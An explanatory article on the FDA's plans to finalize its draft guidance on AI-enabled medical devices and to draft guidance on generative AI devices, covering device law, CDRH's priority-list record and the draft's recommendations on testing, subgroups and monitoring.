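# The FDA's plan to finalize guidance on AI-enabled medical devices and draft guidance on generative AI

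## What the FDA announced in October 2026, and what device guidance is

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH). On 1 October 2026, CDRH published its yearly lists of the guidance documents it plans to issue, covering fiscal 2027 (1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027). In a guidance document, the FDA explains its current thinking on how companies can meet the law, but neither the companies nor the agency are bound by it. Two of the planned documents concern artificial intelligence. CDRH intends to finish its guidance on AI-enabled devices (medical devices with at least one software function that relies on an AI model), which has been in draft since January 2025. It also intends to write draft guidance on generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content.

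Both items are on the "A-list", CDRH's top tier. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, counted seven documents due in final form, including one holdover from the year before, and a single draft, apparently the generative AI one. The AI draft due to be finalized is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management Considerations and Marketing Submission Recommendations* (the "lifecycle draft"). It has moved up from the B-list, where it appeared in the fiscal 2026 lists reproduced in NSF's *FDA's Roadmap for Guidance Documents 2026*. The move was not much of a surprise, because CDRH's director, Michelle Tarver, had already told a conference that the center planned to issue the final version, MedTech Dive reported, and had advised the audience to watch for the center's thinking on generative AI after two advisory committee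 meetings on the subject.

The A-list also includes guidance on surgical robots. CDRH released its draft on robotically assisted surgical devices on 24 September 2026, according to the daily log in the FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), and promised a week later to finalize it within the fiscal year. The lifecycle draft, by comparison, was almost 21 months old when CDRH put it on the list. The surgical robot draft is 50 pages long and covers topics from latency and wireless technology to sterilization and surgeons' training, according to *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026). CDRH also plans to complete guidance on pulse oximeters (the fingertip clips that estimate blood oxygen), but as a second-tier priority.

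The FDA accepted comments on these priorities until 30 November. As of early December 2026, there is no report that it has issued either AI document. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026), a running compilation from public records, had two entries at the start of that week, both final rules about other kinds of software.

The two documents may well be published without "artificial intelligence" in their titles, so anyone who searches for the final lifecycle guidance under its draft title could miss it. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead, and the FDA (2026) has applied it to newly issued public documents since 16 November. The order defines the new term as the same technologies that federal law already calls artificial intelligence, and it creates no new requirement for manufacturers.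 Existing guidance stands as written.

### What the three lists commit the FDA to

CDRH publishes the lists mainly to meet a commitment tied to the fees that device companies pay the FDA to review their products. Congress renews the law behind those fees every five years, and with each renewal the agency agrees to a set of performance goals. One of those goals, according to the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development*, is to post an A-list each year of the prioritized documents CDRH intends to publish, and a B-list of the ones it will publish as resources permit. Since fiscal 2025 CDRH has added an "under construction" list for guidance that it means to develop at some point and that is on neither of the other lists. The FDA's rules on good guidance practices also require a yearly list of possible topics, and each of the agency's product centers publishes its own, as AgencyIQ's *The 176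 guidance documents that FDA is currently working on* explains.

The FDA openly acknowledges that it may delay or drop guidance it "intends to publish." Staff who write guidance also review products, and the agency frequently moves them between the two jobs. Urgent, unplanned documents also delay planned ones. CDRH may remove or change topics during the year, and it may issue guidance that was not on any list. Most importantly, the FDA does not have to publish a listed document if the work would come at the expense of its statutory duties or its deadlines for reviewing companies' applications.

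The FDA has a somewhat firmer goal for drafts it has already issued. It has agreed to act on 80% of them within three years of the end of the comment period, by finalizing the draft, withdrawing it, reopening it for comment or issuing a new one, and on the rest within five years. Even this goal applies only "as resources permit". Comments on the lifecycle draft closed in April 2025, so the three-year deadline falls in April 2028, half a year after fiscal 2027 ends. CDRH could therefore miss its A-list target for the lifecycle guidance and still meet this goal. The generative AI document has no deadline under this goal yet, because the time is counted from the close of a comment period on a draft.

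The FDA's *Notice to Public of Website Location of Center for Devices and Radiological* (2024), which announced the fiscal 2025 lists, opened a docket for public comments on which guidance topics should come first. The agency also accepts proposed wording. A company that wants the generative AI draft sooner can therefore argue for it and submit suggested text.

### What makes a product a device, and how it reaches the market

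All of this guidance concerns medical devices. Whether a product is a device depends mostly on its intended use, which is the purpose for which the manufacturer offers it. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. A device also must not work mainly through chemical action or by being metabolized, which would generally make it a drug. A watch that counts steps for fitness is not a device, but a program on the same watch that looks for an irregular heartbeat is a device if the manufacturer tells buyers it does this.

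Congress has also excluded some kinds of health software from the definition of a device, and the boundary matters a good deal to AI companies. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA to use "device" only in its statutory sense when writing about generative AI, so that loose wording does not lead to regulation of tools outside the definition.

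The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I holds the simplest products, such as tongue depressors. Their makers must follow general rules on registration, labeling, manufacturing quality and similar matters, but most can sell without prior review. For class II, the FDA adds "special controls", which are requirements for a specific type of device, such as a performance test or a warning on the label. Class III is for products, such as implanted pacemakers, that sustain life or could cause serious harm if they failed, and for which the general rules and special controls are not enough.

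A manufacturer that needs authorization sends the FDA a marketing submission, and there are three main routes:

- **510(k)**, named after a section of the Act, is the usual route for class II. The company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of questions about safety or effectiveness, and the company's data must show that the new product is as safe and effective as the old one.
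- **De Novo** is for a product of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. The FDA examines it on its own merits and, if it agrees, creates a new device type in class I or II. Later competitors can then use the product as their predicate.
- **Premarket approval** is the route for class III. The company has to provide valid scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that its own product is reasonably safe and effective. Equivalence to somebody else's product does not help.

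One of the rules that the FDA published on 30 November 2026 followed a De Novo decision about software that analyzes images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a pill-sized camera. The FDA had put this software in class II in December 2023. The Priority Review reports that the new order wrote that classification into the federal regulations, with special controls against risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. Rivals could use the 510(k) route from the 2023 decision onward, without waiting for the formal rule.

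The great majority of AI-enabled devices have come through 510(k), many of them for reading medical images, and some in the industry would like to skip even that. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that the FDA had rejected a petition for a partial exemption covering software that detects findings on radiology images or moves urgent cases up the queue. (A Federal Register notice headed with the same exemption followed on 16 September 2026, so the position may have shifted since.)

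### From draft to final

The FDA's regulations set a standard process for major guidance. The agency publishes a draft, announces it in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal) and invites comments, typically for 60 or 90 days. Staff then read the comments, revise the text and publish the final version. The FDA can skip the comment stage and put a document into effect immediately only if it decides that asking the public first is not feasible or appropriate.

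The FDA does not have to explain its revisions in detail. In its latest report on its guidance practices, the agency said it would not provide a full summary of the comments or a line-by-line account of its changes, according to Medtech Insight's *US FDA Announces Updated Guidance Process*. Manufacturers who built their plans on the 2025 draft of the lifecycle guidance will therefore have to compare it with the final version themselves. The agency also declined to widen the category of guidance that takes effect without prior comment.

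The generative AI document is at an earlier stage. On 18 August 2026 the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative devices, with questions on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards. A discussion paper comes before the formal process begins, and The ASCO Post notes that this one is neither draft nor final guidance. It drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. CDRH now has to turn that advice into a draft, take comments and revise it. Even if CDRH meets its schedule by publishing the draft on the last day of fiscal 2027, final guidance on generative AI is unlikely before 2028.

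### Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

On paper, a manufacturer can ignore guidance. The law requires it to show substantial equivalence, or safety and effectiveness, and it may use any method that meets that requirement. The FDA cannot reject a product merely because the company did not follow a recommendation; it must base the rejection on the statute or the regulations.

FDA reviewers have less freedom, because the same good-guidance rules let agency employees depart from a guidance document only with an appropriate justification and a supervisor's agreement. Suppose that a final guidance recommends reporting an algorithm's accuracy separately for each make of scanner, and a company submits one overall figure. The reviewer will probably ask for the breakdown, which puts the review on hold until the company either runs the analysis or argues that it doesn't need one.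 Running the analysis nearly always costs the company less than spending months on the argument. The next company hears about this and includes the breakdown from the start, so the recommendation becomes the norm without anyone enforcing it.

NSF, which advises manufacturers, tells them that new guidance documents "always mean new requirements". That is wrong as a statement of law but close to right as advice to a firm with a launch date. It leaves out the benefit that firms can learn from published guidance what reviewers tend to ask. This helps start-ups most, because a company with fifty past submissions already knows.

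Drafts also have some of this influence. The FDA marks them as not for implementation, and reviewers should not hold companies to them. But a draft is often the only public account of the agency's thinking on a subject, and a device can take years to develop. A manufacturer that began designing an AI product in 2025 had to design for some set of expectations, and the lifecycle draft was the obvious choice.

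### A model that flags a bleed and a model that writes the report

One kind of software checks the head scans of patients with suspected strokes for signs of bleeding in the brain. If it finds any, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. The company trained the software's model and froze it before selling it, so the same scan always gets the same yes-or-no answer about that one condition.

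Testing such a product is laborious but conceptually simple. The company collects scans that experts have already diagnosed, runs the software on them and counts how many it gets right. In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed. If the software flags 93 of those 100, its sensitivity is 93%. If it doesn't flag 855 of the other 900, its specificity is 95%. A reviewer can compare those two figures with the predicate's. The hospital can calculate them again two years later, after it has bought new scanners, to see whether the software has got worse, a decline known as drift.

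A generative model could write the radiologist's report from the same scan instead of raising a flag. Its output would be several paragraphs about everything visible in the image. It can miss the bleed, put it on the wrong side, describe a fracture that isn't there, or get every finding right but word the conclusion so cautiously that the emergency doctor overlooks it. Two runs on the same scan may produce different wording, and two good radiologists would also write different reports, so there is no single correct text to compare it with. Somebody has to decide which errors matter and how much. The device maker may also have built the product on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that often belongs to another company, which can change it on its own schedule.

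This strains the 510(k) route in particular. A company can find a predicate for a narrow intended use such as "flags suspected bleeding on a head scan," but "writes the report" covers hundreds of conditions at once. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes an even wider category, from informational tools for patients to systems that can initiate clinical orders. A product belongs in the category if the generative model is integral to the device's output or function. A bleed detector doesn't qualify just because its maker used a chatbot to write the user manual.

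The FDA's reason for using separate documents is partly these differences. According to The ASCO Post's summary of the discussion paper, the FDA treats generative devices as unlike the ones it usually regulates because of their potential, wide-ranging characteristics and risks. Timing is probably the other reason. When the FDA published the lifecycle draft in January 2025, it asked whether its recommendations dealt adequately with generative AI, so it had not ruled out a single document then. Adding a full treatment of generative models now would introduce substantial material that the public has never commented on, and quite possibly require another draft. With two documents, CDRH can finish the part it has already consulted on.

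The two documents overlap, though. A device that writes radiology reports relies on an AI model, so it is an AI-enabled device by the FDA's definition, and the lifecycle guidance will apply to it to the extent that its recommendations fit. If CDRH keeps to its list, the maker of such a product will have a final guidance written largely for other kinds of software and a draft guidance for its own kind that reviewers are not yet supposed to apply.

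## The annual priority lists and how often the FDA keeps to them

CDRH keeps to its A-list a little more than half the time. In fiscal 2025, the latest year with a complete record, it published ten of the 17 documents on the list before the year ended, was late with three, and gave up on four.

The user-fee agreements require the FDA to post the lists but not to finish the documents on them, and they give priority to review deadlines, so the FDA does not break the agreements when it leaves documents unfinished. The FDA first agreed to post the lists in the 2012 agreement, known as MDUFA III after the Medical Device User Fee Amendments, and renewed the commitment in 2017 and 2022.

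### The AI guidance, list by list

The lifecycle guidance has not always been a top priority on these lists. Citeline's *Guidance On Regulating AI As A Medical Device Not Top 2023 Priority* reported in autumn 2022 that CDRH had left AI off its top tier for fiscal 2023. Medtech Insight's *What A Difference A Year Makes; AI Makes The A-List* reported that Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who works with the device industry, was "heartbroken". CDRH put AI on the A-list the following year.

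| Fiscal year | List | What CDRH planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not on the A-list | No priority document | No draft |
| 2024 | A-list | Draft | No draft by 30 September 2024 |
| 2025 | A-list | Draft | Draft on 7 January 2025 |
| 2026 | B-list | Final version | No final version by 30 September 2026 |
| 2027 | A-list | Final version | Still pending in early December 2026 |

The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2024(FY2024)* contains the entry for fiscal 2024, and its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* contains the one for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2025, the agency marked the draft as an A-list document when it reported the draft's publication.

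So the draft was on the A-list twice before the FDA issued it. When the fiscal 2025 list appeared, MedTech Dive pointed out that both of CDRH's AI documents (this one and the guidance on change plans, which let a manufacturer make pre-authorized changes) were still at the same stage as a year earlier. The lifecycle draft came out about three months into the new fiscal year, as one of seven device-related guidance documents that the FDA dated 7 January 2025. That was less than two weeks before the change of administration, and the timing strongly suggests that the agency was trying to clear pending work first.

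CDRH then moved the final version down to the B-list for fiscal 2026, to be published if resources permitted. It evidently lacked the resources to publish it. The draft on surgical robots started that year on the under-construction list but came out before the year ended, so a document's tier isn't the only thing that determines when it appears.

### Counting fiscal 2025

Anyone can check CDRH's record, because Congress wrote a reporting duty into the 2022 user-fee law. Within 30 days of the end of each quarter, the FDA has to post the titles of the device guidance it has issued. The FDA's *FY 2025 Real Time Report* covers the whole of that year and gives a date for each of 33 documents. Fitzgerald (2025), writing for the consultancy Emergo by UL, set out the planned documents item by item. Matching the two gives this result for the A-list:

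| Outcome | Number | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| On time, in the planned form | 9 | AI lifecycle (draft); pulse oximeters (draft); change plans for AI devices; cybersecurity; device shortages; outside review of 510(k)s; meetings with the FDA before submission; fee relief for small businesses; diagnostic tests in a declared emergency |
| On time, but as a draft instead of a final version | 1 | Validating tests for emerging pathogens |
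| Late | 3 | Menstrual products (October 2025); real-world evidence (December 2025); respirators (April 2026) |
| Dropped | 4 | Two on laboratory-developed tests; labeling of in vitro diagnostics; diagnostics for an outbreak without a declared emergency |

That is 59% on time, or 53% if the pathogen document doesn't count. (MedTech Dive counted seven drafts on the A-list where Fitzgerald has six. An eighteenth document would change the percentages only slightly.)

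CDRH gives itself a better score in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*, where it reported publishing "11 of 15" documents from the fiscal 2025 lists (ten from the A-list and one from the B-list), or 73%. But by Fitzgerald's table, the two lists held 19 documents. The agency's 15 equals the 11 it published plus the four it dropped, so it seems to have left out the four it carried over into fiscal 2026: the three late ones in the table and a B-list draft on device software. With those included, the score is 11 of 19, or 58%. Leaving them out is a strange way to measure punctuality, since delaying a document by a year doesn't lower the score.

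Fitzgerald's score is much lower, at six of 17, or 35%. Most of the gap comes from three documents that Fitzgerald didn't count. Fitzgerald listed the ones on shortages and small businesses as unplanned extras, apparently because CDRH had changed their titles, and placed the one on emergency diagnostics in fiscal 2026, although the FDA dates it 23 September 2025. Including all three brings Fitzgerald's count to nine as well. The FDA's report has a similar problem with titles. It flags only eight documents as A-list items, and CDRH's claimed total of ten includes two more that the report doesn't flag, on shortages and emerging pathogens.

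CDRH dropped the four documents for a reason that had little to do with workload. Two of them were to explain how the FDA would apply a 2024 rule that extended its oversight of laboratory-developed tests, which a laboratory designs and runs itself. Laboratories sued, and a federal court struck the rule down in March 2025, leaving very little to explain. Neither AI document depends on a contested rule in this way.

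Most of what the FDA publishes isn't on the lists. Of the 33 documents in the fiscal 2025 report, 22 match nothing on the A-list or B-list. A manufacturer that watched only the lists would have missed those 22, though some were minor updates or came mainly from the agency's drug centers.

### Other years, and what an A-list place is worth

The fiscal 2026 A-list was much shorter, with eight documents. The FDA's *FY 2026 Real Time Report* for the first quarter lists three as published by Christmas 2025: the draft on menstrual products, a draft on quality management information and the final guidance on real-world evidence (data from ordinary care, such as health records). The draft on respirators followed in the spring, according to a Federal Register notice, so CDRH published at least half the list. These records don't show what happened to the other four, which were final versions on change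 plans for devices in general, on patients' preferences and on tests for emerging pathogens, and a draft on device software. Three of the four published documents, on menstrual products, respirators and real-world evidence, were left over from the fiscal 2025 A-list.

For fiscal 2023, CDRH reported publishing 12 of the 18 documents on its two lists, ten of them from the A-list. If it left out postponed documents that year too, the true share was lower. The fiscal 2024 A-list began with 21 documents, three of which were to be final versions. CDRH finished one of those three on time, the guidance on remanufacturing devices.

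The delays were often short, though. The other two final versions due in fiscal 2024 came out in December 2024 and January 2025. The AI lifecycle and pulse oximeter drafts, due in the same year, also came out that January. The menstrual products guidance missed the fiscal 2025 deadline by four weeks and the real-world evidence guidance by eleven. The respirator guidance took about half a year longer. CDRH also meets some deadlines narrowly. It published two listed documents on 23 and 24 September 2025, in the last eight days of the fiscal year. If the lifecycle guidance hasn't appeared by August 2027, that will be weak evidence of whether it will come out on time.

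CDRH does far better against its three-year goal for acting on drafts. It met the goal for 106 of the 118 drafts issued from fiscal 2016 to 2022, or 90%, according to the combined figures on the agency's fiscal 2026 page. Withdrawing a draft or reopening its comment period also counts as acting on it, so the share finalized could be lower than 90%. The figures still suggest that CDRH rarely leaves a draft untouched for years.

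From all this, the lifecycle guidance probably has a somewhat better than even chance of coming out in final form by 30 September 2027. The text exists, the comments closed long ago and CDRH has just moved it up a tier. The generative AI draft looks more like an even bet, or slightly worse. CDRH has to write it from the beginning and work through the 500-odd comments on the discussion paper first. In fiscal 2025 it published only two of its six A-list drafts on time, against seven of 11 final versions. (In fiscal 2026 the drafts did better than the final versions, at least on the incomplete record, so that difference may be mostly noise.)

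### What Tarver said in April 2026

In April 2026, CDRH's director, Michelle Tarver, confirmed the plan for a final lifecycle guidance at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation. CDRH was still reviewing comments on the draft a year after the comment period had closed, and the account in MedTech Dive (2026) includes no target date for the final version.

Tarver did mention a date in the same talk, but it was for generative AI, not the final lifecycle guidance. After the two advisory committee meetings, in 2024 on how to regulate generative AI and in 2025 on digital mental health devices, the audience should, Tarver said, "look toward the end of this year for some initial thoughts."

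The FDA (2026) published its initial thoughts on generative AI early, in a discussion paper issued in August. The lifecycle guidance, for which Tarver had given no date, is still pending. Tarver's forecasts therefore have a decent record, if only because they were so modest. CDRH issued the new paper before finishing the older guidance, possibly because the same few experts had to work on both.

### What could delay the documents or speed them up

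Staffing is the obvious constraint. CDRH had 2,260 employees in 2024, and ProPublica reported in August 2025 that the center had lost about 22% of its staff through cuts and departures, which would be roughly 500 people. MedTech Dive reported that the center left the usual headcount out of its annual report for 2025 and that a government spokesperson would not provide one. The cuts also affected experts in AI and digital health, although the agency later reinstated some employees.

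The center received 21,780 submissions in 2025, about 5% more than the year before, and authorized 124 novel devices, up from 120, according to its annual report. It issued 21 guidance documents, down from 38. (The fiscal 2025 report gives a count of 33, but it starts in October 2024 and includes guidance led by other parts of the FDA.) Reviews held up while guidance fell by almost half, roughly as the fee agreements would lead one to expect. But the administration also wanted fewer rules, and the figures can't show whether the center lacked the people to write guidance or its superiors didn't want it written.

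CDRH has since started hiring again. RAPS's *Tarver*, whose headline refers to a "recruiting tear", reported that the center's leaders told an industry conference in Boston in October 2026 that they were focusing on restaffing after the previous year's layoffs. This should help, but perhaps not quickly, because new reviewers have to learn the job before experienced ones can leave the review queue to write guidance, and people who know both machine learning and device law are hard to find.

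The next user-fee agreement, MDUFA VI, complicates the timetable. The current agreement expires in September 2027, the same month as the deadline for the fiscal 2027 A-list, and its successor will run through 2032, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA formally kicks off medical device user fee negotiations*. Orr (2026), in *FDA Budget Request Reflects $1B Planned CDRH Spending*, put the center's proposed budget for fiscal 2027 at about $1 billion, of which $539 million would come from user fees. The president signed the present law only on 30 September 2022, the final day of that fiscal year. CDRH's leaders said in Boston that they were optimistic about the new agreement. If Congress runs late anyway, the center could spend the last weeks of the fiscal year, when it has published listed guidance before, preparing to lose more than half of its income.

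A new agreement could also commit the FDA to publishing particular AI guidance. That would help, but it would not guarantee publication on time. Both a statute and the current fee agreement required the final guidance on real-world evidence, and the FDA still did not publish it by the end of fiscal 2025. According to the FDA, neither a statute nor the current agreement required the lifecycle draft.

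The administration's wish for lighter regulation could either delay guidance or speed it up. McDermott's *CDRH Looks Ahead With FY 2025 Proposed Guidance Agenda* predicted that the incoming administration would revisit the inherited list and probably issue its own in early 2025. CDRH instead seems to have worked from the old list and dropped items from it. In January 2026, the FDA issued two digital health guidances without advance notice, which exempted some wellness features and some software that supports doctors' decisions from device regulation. Neither subject was on the fiscal 2026 lists, so guidance that relaxes requirements can evidently be issued ahead of listed items.

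The lifecycle guidance fits less naturally with the push for lighter regulation, because it recommends what companies should put in their submissions, and officials who want less paperwork may well shorten it before they approve it. But withholding it wouldn't relieve manufacturers of any legal requirement. CDRH moved the document up from the B-list under this same administration, so the push for lighter regulation is probably not delaying it.

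## The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that awaits its final version

The FDA's draft lifecycle guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is 64 pages long, including 25 pages of appendices. The body follows the order of a marketing submission. For each part of the submission, the agency explains why it wants the information, what the company should include and where to put it.

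The FDA wrote the draft guidance to apply broadly. The agency defines a model as a mathematical construct that makes a prediction or inference from new data, so both a decision tree with six branches and a neural network with millions of adjustable weights qualify.

AI engineers often use "validation" for the stage when they tune a model and pick the best version, but in device law it means objective evidence that the product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A company that reports "validation accuracy" in the engineers' sense is giving the FDA a score from data it used to build the product, and such scores tend to be inflated. The FDA wants companies to call training and tuning "development" and to use "validation" only for the final test.

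An invented product will make the steps easier to follow. Suppose a company has built a scan reader, which is software that marks signs of a lung disease on chest scans for a radiologist to check. In its final test the software detects 180 of the 200 patients who have the disease, a sensitivity of 90%. (All figures for the scan reader are made up.)

### Description, labeling and risk

The file opens with a description of the device, which should state plainly that the product uses AI, then give its inputs and outputs, the equipment it works with, who will use it and when in a patient's care. The company should also list everything a user can adjust. These details guard against a hospital running a product that differs from the one the FDA reviewed. For instance, if hospitals can lower the scan reader's alert threshold, it will catch more disease but raise more false alarms, so the 90% figure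 applies to only one setting. The FDA therefore asks for performance at each setting and a way for the radiologist to see which one is on.

For the user interface, screenshots, sample reports or a recorded demonstration let reviewers see what the radiologist will see. The labeling should explain what the output means, where the training and test data came from, how well the device performs overall and in important subgroups, and what its known limits are. This information is meant to keep a competent user from misunderstanding a working device, perhaps by taking the absence of a mark as proof of a healthy lung. The FDA also points out that a hospital's records and the device may both have a field called "sex", but one may hold sex at birth and the other what the patient reported.

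The risk assessment follows ISO 14971, the international standard for medical devices. The company lists the hazards in normal use and when something breaks, including those caused by user error, then estimates the risks and reduces any that are unacceptable. For AI, the FDA adds risks from missing or confusing information. For example, a heat map showing which part of a scan influenced the model can increase a doctor's confidence in the output, but a badly designed one can seriously mislead. The FDA wants companies to test such displays on the people who will use them.

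In an appendix, the FDA also says that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in some group of patients, may not be enough to control that risk.

### Data and model

The FDA regards the model as part of how the device works, just as a drug's chemistry is part of how the drug works, so it wants to know where the model's data came from. It is mainly concerned that a model may have learned the wrong thing. If all the diseased patients in the training data went through the same scanner, the model may learn to recognize the scanner instead of the disease. It may also learn to look for rulers if they appear in the photographs of melanomas but not in those of harmless moles.

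Testing won't expose this if the test data have the same quirk. The FDA therefore recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, and that the company keep the test data away from its developers. Data from at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites may be appropriate. If the scan reader's developers trained it on scans from two Boston hospitals, a good test might use scans from Arizona, Georgia and Minnesota. A company that relies on data from foreign patients should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the United States.

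Somebody also has to decide which 200 patients have the disease. The FDA calls the best available answer the reference standard and asks how uncertain it is. If a panel of radiologists decided, the company should report how many there were, their qualifications, what they were shown and how often they disagreed. Otherwise the 90% could partly measure how closely the software matches one panel's habits.

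The description of the model should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent one. It should cover the architecture, the training method, how the company chose its thresholds and, if the company started from a pretrained model, the dataset used to train it. These details help reviewers find inherited defects. A company that builds on another firm's foundation model will often be unable to supply them, which is one reason the discussion paper on generative AI returned to the subject.

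The FDA ends the document with the example of a fictitious program that screens for "Disease X" using electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The program's sensitivity is 87% on data held back during development and 84% on 25,000 patients from five health systems. A small drop like this is common when a model is used at new hospitals, and it shows why the FDA doesn't accept the development score as evidence.

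### The final test, and a subgroup of 20

The company should write down its success criteria, sample size and statistical analysis before the test begins, and should not adjust the model after seeing the results. Otherwise it could try several analyses and report the most favorable one.

The 90% figure is also not enough to judge a product that assists a doctor. In medical imaging, the FDA usually looks first to a reader study, in which radiologists read scans with and without the software. Software that finds 90% of cases adds little if radiologists already find the same ones. It could even do harm if radiologists stop checking the areas it doesn't mark.

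Every performance figure should come with a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true values that fit the result. For a result of 180 out of 200, the interval runs from about 85% to 93%. The FDA wants companies to compare the lower end of the interval, rather than the 90%, with their goal. If the company's goal were a sensitivity of at least 80%, the scan reader would pass.

A company can also make its product look more accurate by discarding difficult cases. The FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect skin disease, except that one rejects more photographs as too poor to analyze. That app will probably appear more accurate, because many of the photographs it rejected were hard to classify. The remedy is to count rejected cases as failures and recalculate the accuracy. If the scan reader had rejected the scans of ten more diseased patients,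 its sensitivity would be 180 out of 210, or 86%, and the confidence interval would start at about 80%, which leaves almost no margin.

Only 20 of the 200 diseased patients are under 40, and the software detects 16 of them. That is 80%, compared with 90% for all diseased patients, but the confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. At the lower end, the software misses about two in five diseased patients under 40, and at the upper end, it detects a slightly higher share of them than of diseased patients overall.

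The gap could easily be due to chance. Even if the software detected 90% of diseased patients at every age, it would still miss four or more in a group of 20 about one time in eight. The FDA wants results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and scanner brand, among others. A company that checks ten separate groups of 20 has roughly a three-in-four chance of finding at least one with that many misses, even if its product works equally well for everyone.

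A reassuring result would settle just as little. If the software had detected 18 of the 20, the company could report 90% for young patients too, but with an interval of about 70 to 97%. Only more patients would help:

| Diseased patients | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (all ages) | 180 | 90% | 85 to 93% |
| 20 (under 40) | 16 | 80% | 58 to 92% |
| 60 (under 40) | 48 | 80% | 68 to 88% |
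| 250 (under 40) | 200 | 80% | 75 to 84% |

With 60 young patients, the same 80% would be fairly good evidence of a real weakness, because the interval would no longer include 90%. But young patients are a tenth of the sample, so the company would need 600 diseased patients to get 60 young ones if it enrolled everyone who turned up. Recruiting young patients deliberately would be much cheaper.

If the company wants to advertise that the scan reader works in patients under 40, the FDA expects a subgroup large enough to support that claim statistically, and 20 patients are too few. If the company makes no such claim, the subgroup can be smaller, as long as the company tries to include "reasonable numbers" of patients. Either way, it should report the 80% with its interval.

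The company should also check whether age is the cause. If most of the young patients came from one hospital with an old scanner, the scanner may be the cause, and the results by site and equipment will help show that. The company can't adjust the model and run the same test again, because the 200 patients would no longer be independent of the model's development. If the weakness is real and serious, a warning on the label may not be enough. The company may have to retrain the model and test it on new patients, or exclude people under 40 from the intended use.

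The FDA doesn't specify how many patients are reasonable, or what its reviewers should conclude from an interval of 58 to 92%. Its worked example is not much help. The FDA left the subgroup intervals blank because the example is fictitious. The smallest racial group makes up 0.3% of the 25,000 patients, or 75 people. About 15 of them would have Disease X at the study's overall rate, so the interval for sensitivity would be more than 30 percentage points wide. The FDA warned that the program's performance may be uncertain in people under 40, who number about 2,500 in the sample, but it gave no such warning about the group of 75.

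### After the sale, under attack and in public

The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep measuring a device's performance after they sell it, because performance can drift over time. If the scan reader's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it will miss two in ten diseased patients instead of one, and no single radiologist is likely to notice. A good monitoring plan tracks changes in the patients, the incoming data and the users' behavior, and sets out how the company will fix problems and tell its customers. The company can also use a change plan to get some fixes authorized in advance.

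The plan is optional for most devices. The FDA generally doesn't require one for a 510(k) unless the rules for that type of device already do. It may require monitoring for a new device type in a De Novo decision, or as a condition of premarket approval. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions with or without a plan, but a missed finding is hard to recognize as a malfunction because the device just leaves the scan unmarked.

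Monitoring is also harder than the worked example suggests. There the software recalculates its own performance every six months and emails the hospital and the manufacturer if the result is out of range. But to calculate sensitivity, someone has to know which patients the software missed, and hospitals rarely order a heart scan for a patient whose screening result was negative. The hospital could work out how many of the alarms were false but not how many cases went undetected. (The FDA sought separate comments on measuring real-world performance later in 2025.)

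The FDA asks companies to run at least two kinds of cybersecurity test, one that feeds the software malformed input and one in which testers try to break in. It also wants them to consider attackers who corrupt the training data, copy the model, extract patients' data from it or alter an image so that the model misreads it. The list of threats also includes overfitting, bias and drift. An attacker could cause any of these, but they usually happen without one, so the final version could leave them out of the cybersecurity section without much harm.

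Last, the draft guidance covers the public summary that the FDA posts for most authorizations, which is all that most hospitals and researchers will ever see of the file. It recommends that the summary state that the device uses AI, name the type of model, give the size and source of the datasets and the demographics of the patients, and explain how the company kept test data separate from training data. This should let buyers check, before choosing a product, whether anyone tested it on patients like theirs.

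A company can put the same information in a model card, a short standardized description of the model, its performance and its limits. The card is voluntary, and the FDA doesn't prescribe a format. The worked example also gives counts, which buyers may find more useful than percentages. Among 1,000 people, 200 of whom have Disease X, the program correctly flags 168 and wrongly flags 136.

### The devices already authorized

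A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, none of which used generative AI. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) analyzed the agency's public list as updated that month and found 1,614 authorizations up to the end of June. These included 1,553 510(k) clearances (96.2%), 40 De Novo decisions and 21 premarket approvals. Annual authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Some products appear more than once because each new version may need its own authorization. After merging these, Alshahrani counted 1,195 distinct devices. Radiology accounts for 76% of the entries.

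About a quarter of the entries are ultrasound machines, CT scanners and other imaging equipment with built-in AI. A company that uses AI to reduce noise in an image may reasonably test it without a study on patients, which matters when reading the studies that follow.

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, read the public documents for all 903 devices that the FDA had listed by the end of August 2024. Companies reported a clinical performance study for 505 of them (56%) and stated that there was none for 218 (24%). For the other 180, the documents didn't make clear whether there had been a study. Among the 505 studies, 12 were randomized, 41 were prospective without randomization, 193 used existing records, and the rest had no stated design. Only 29% had results or other information by sex, and 23% by age.

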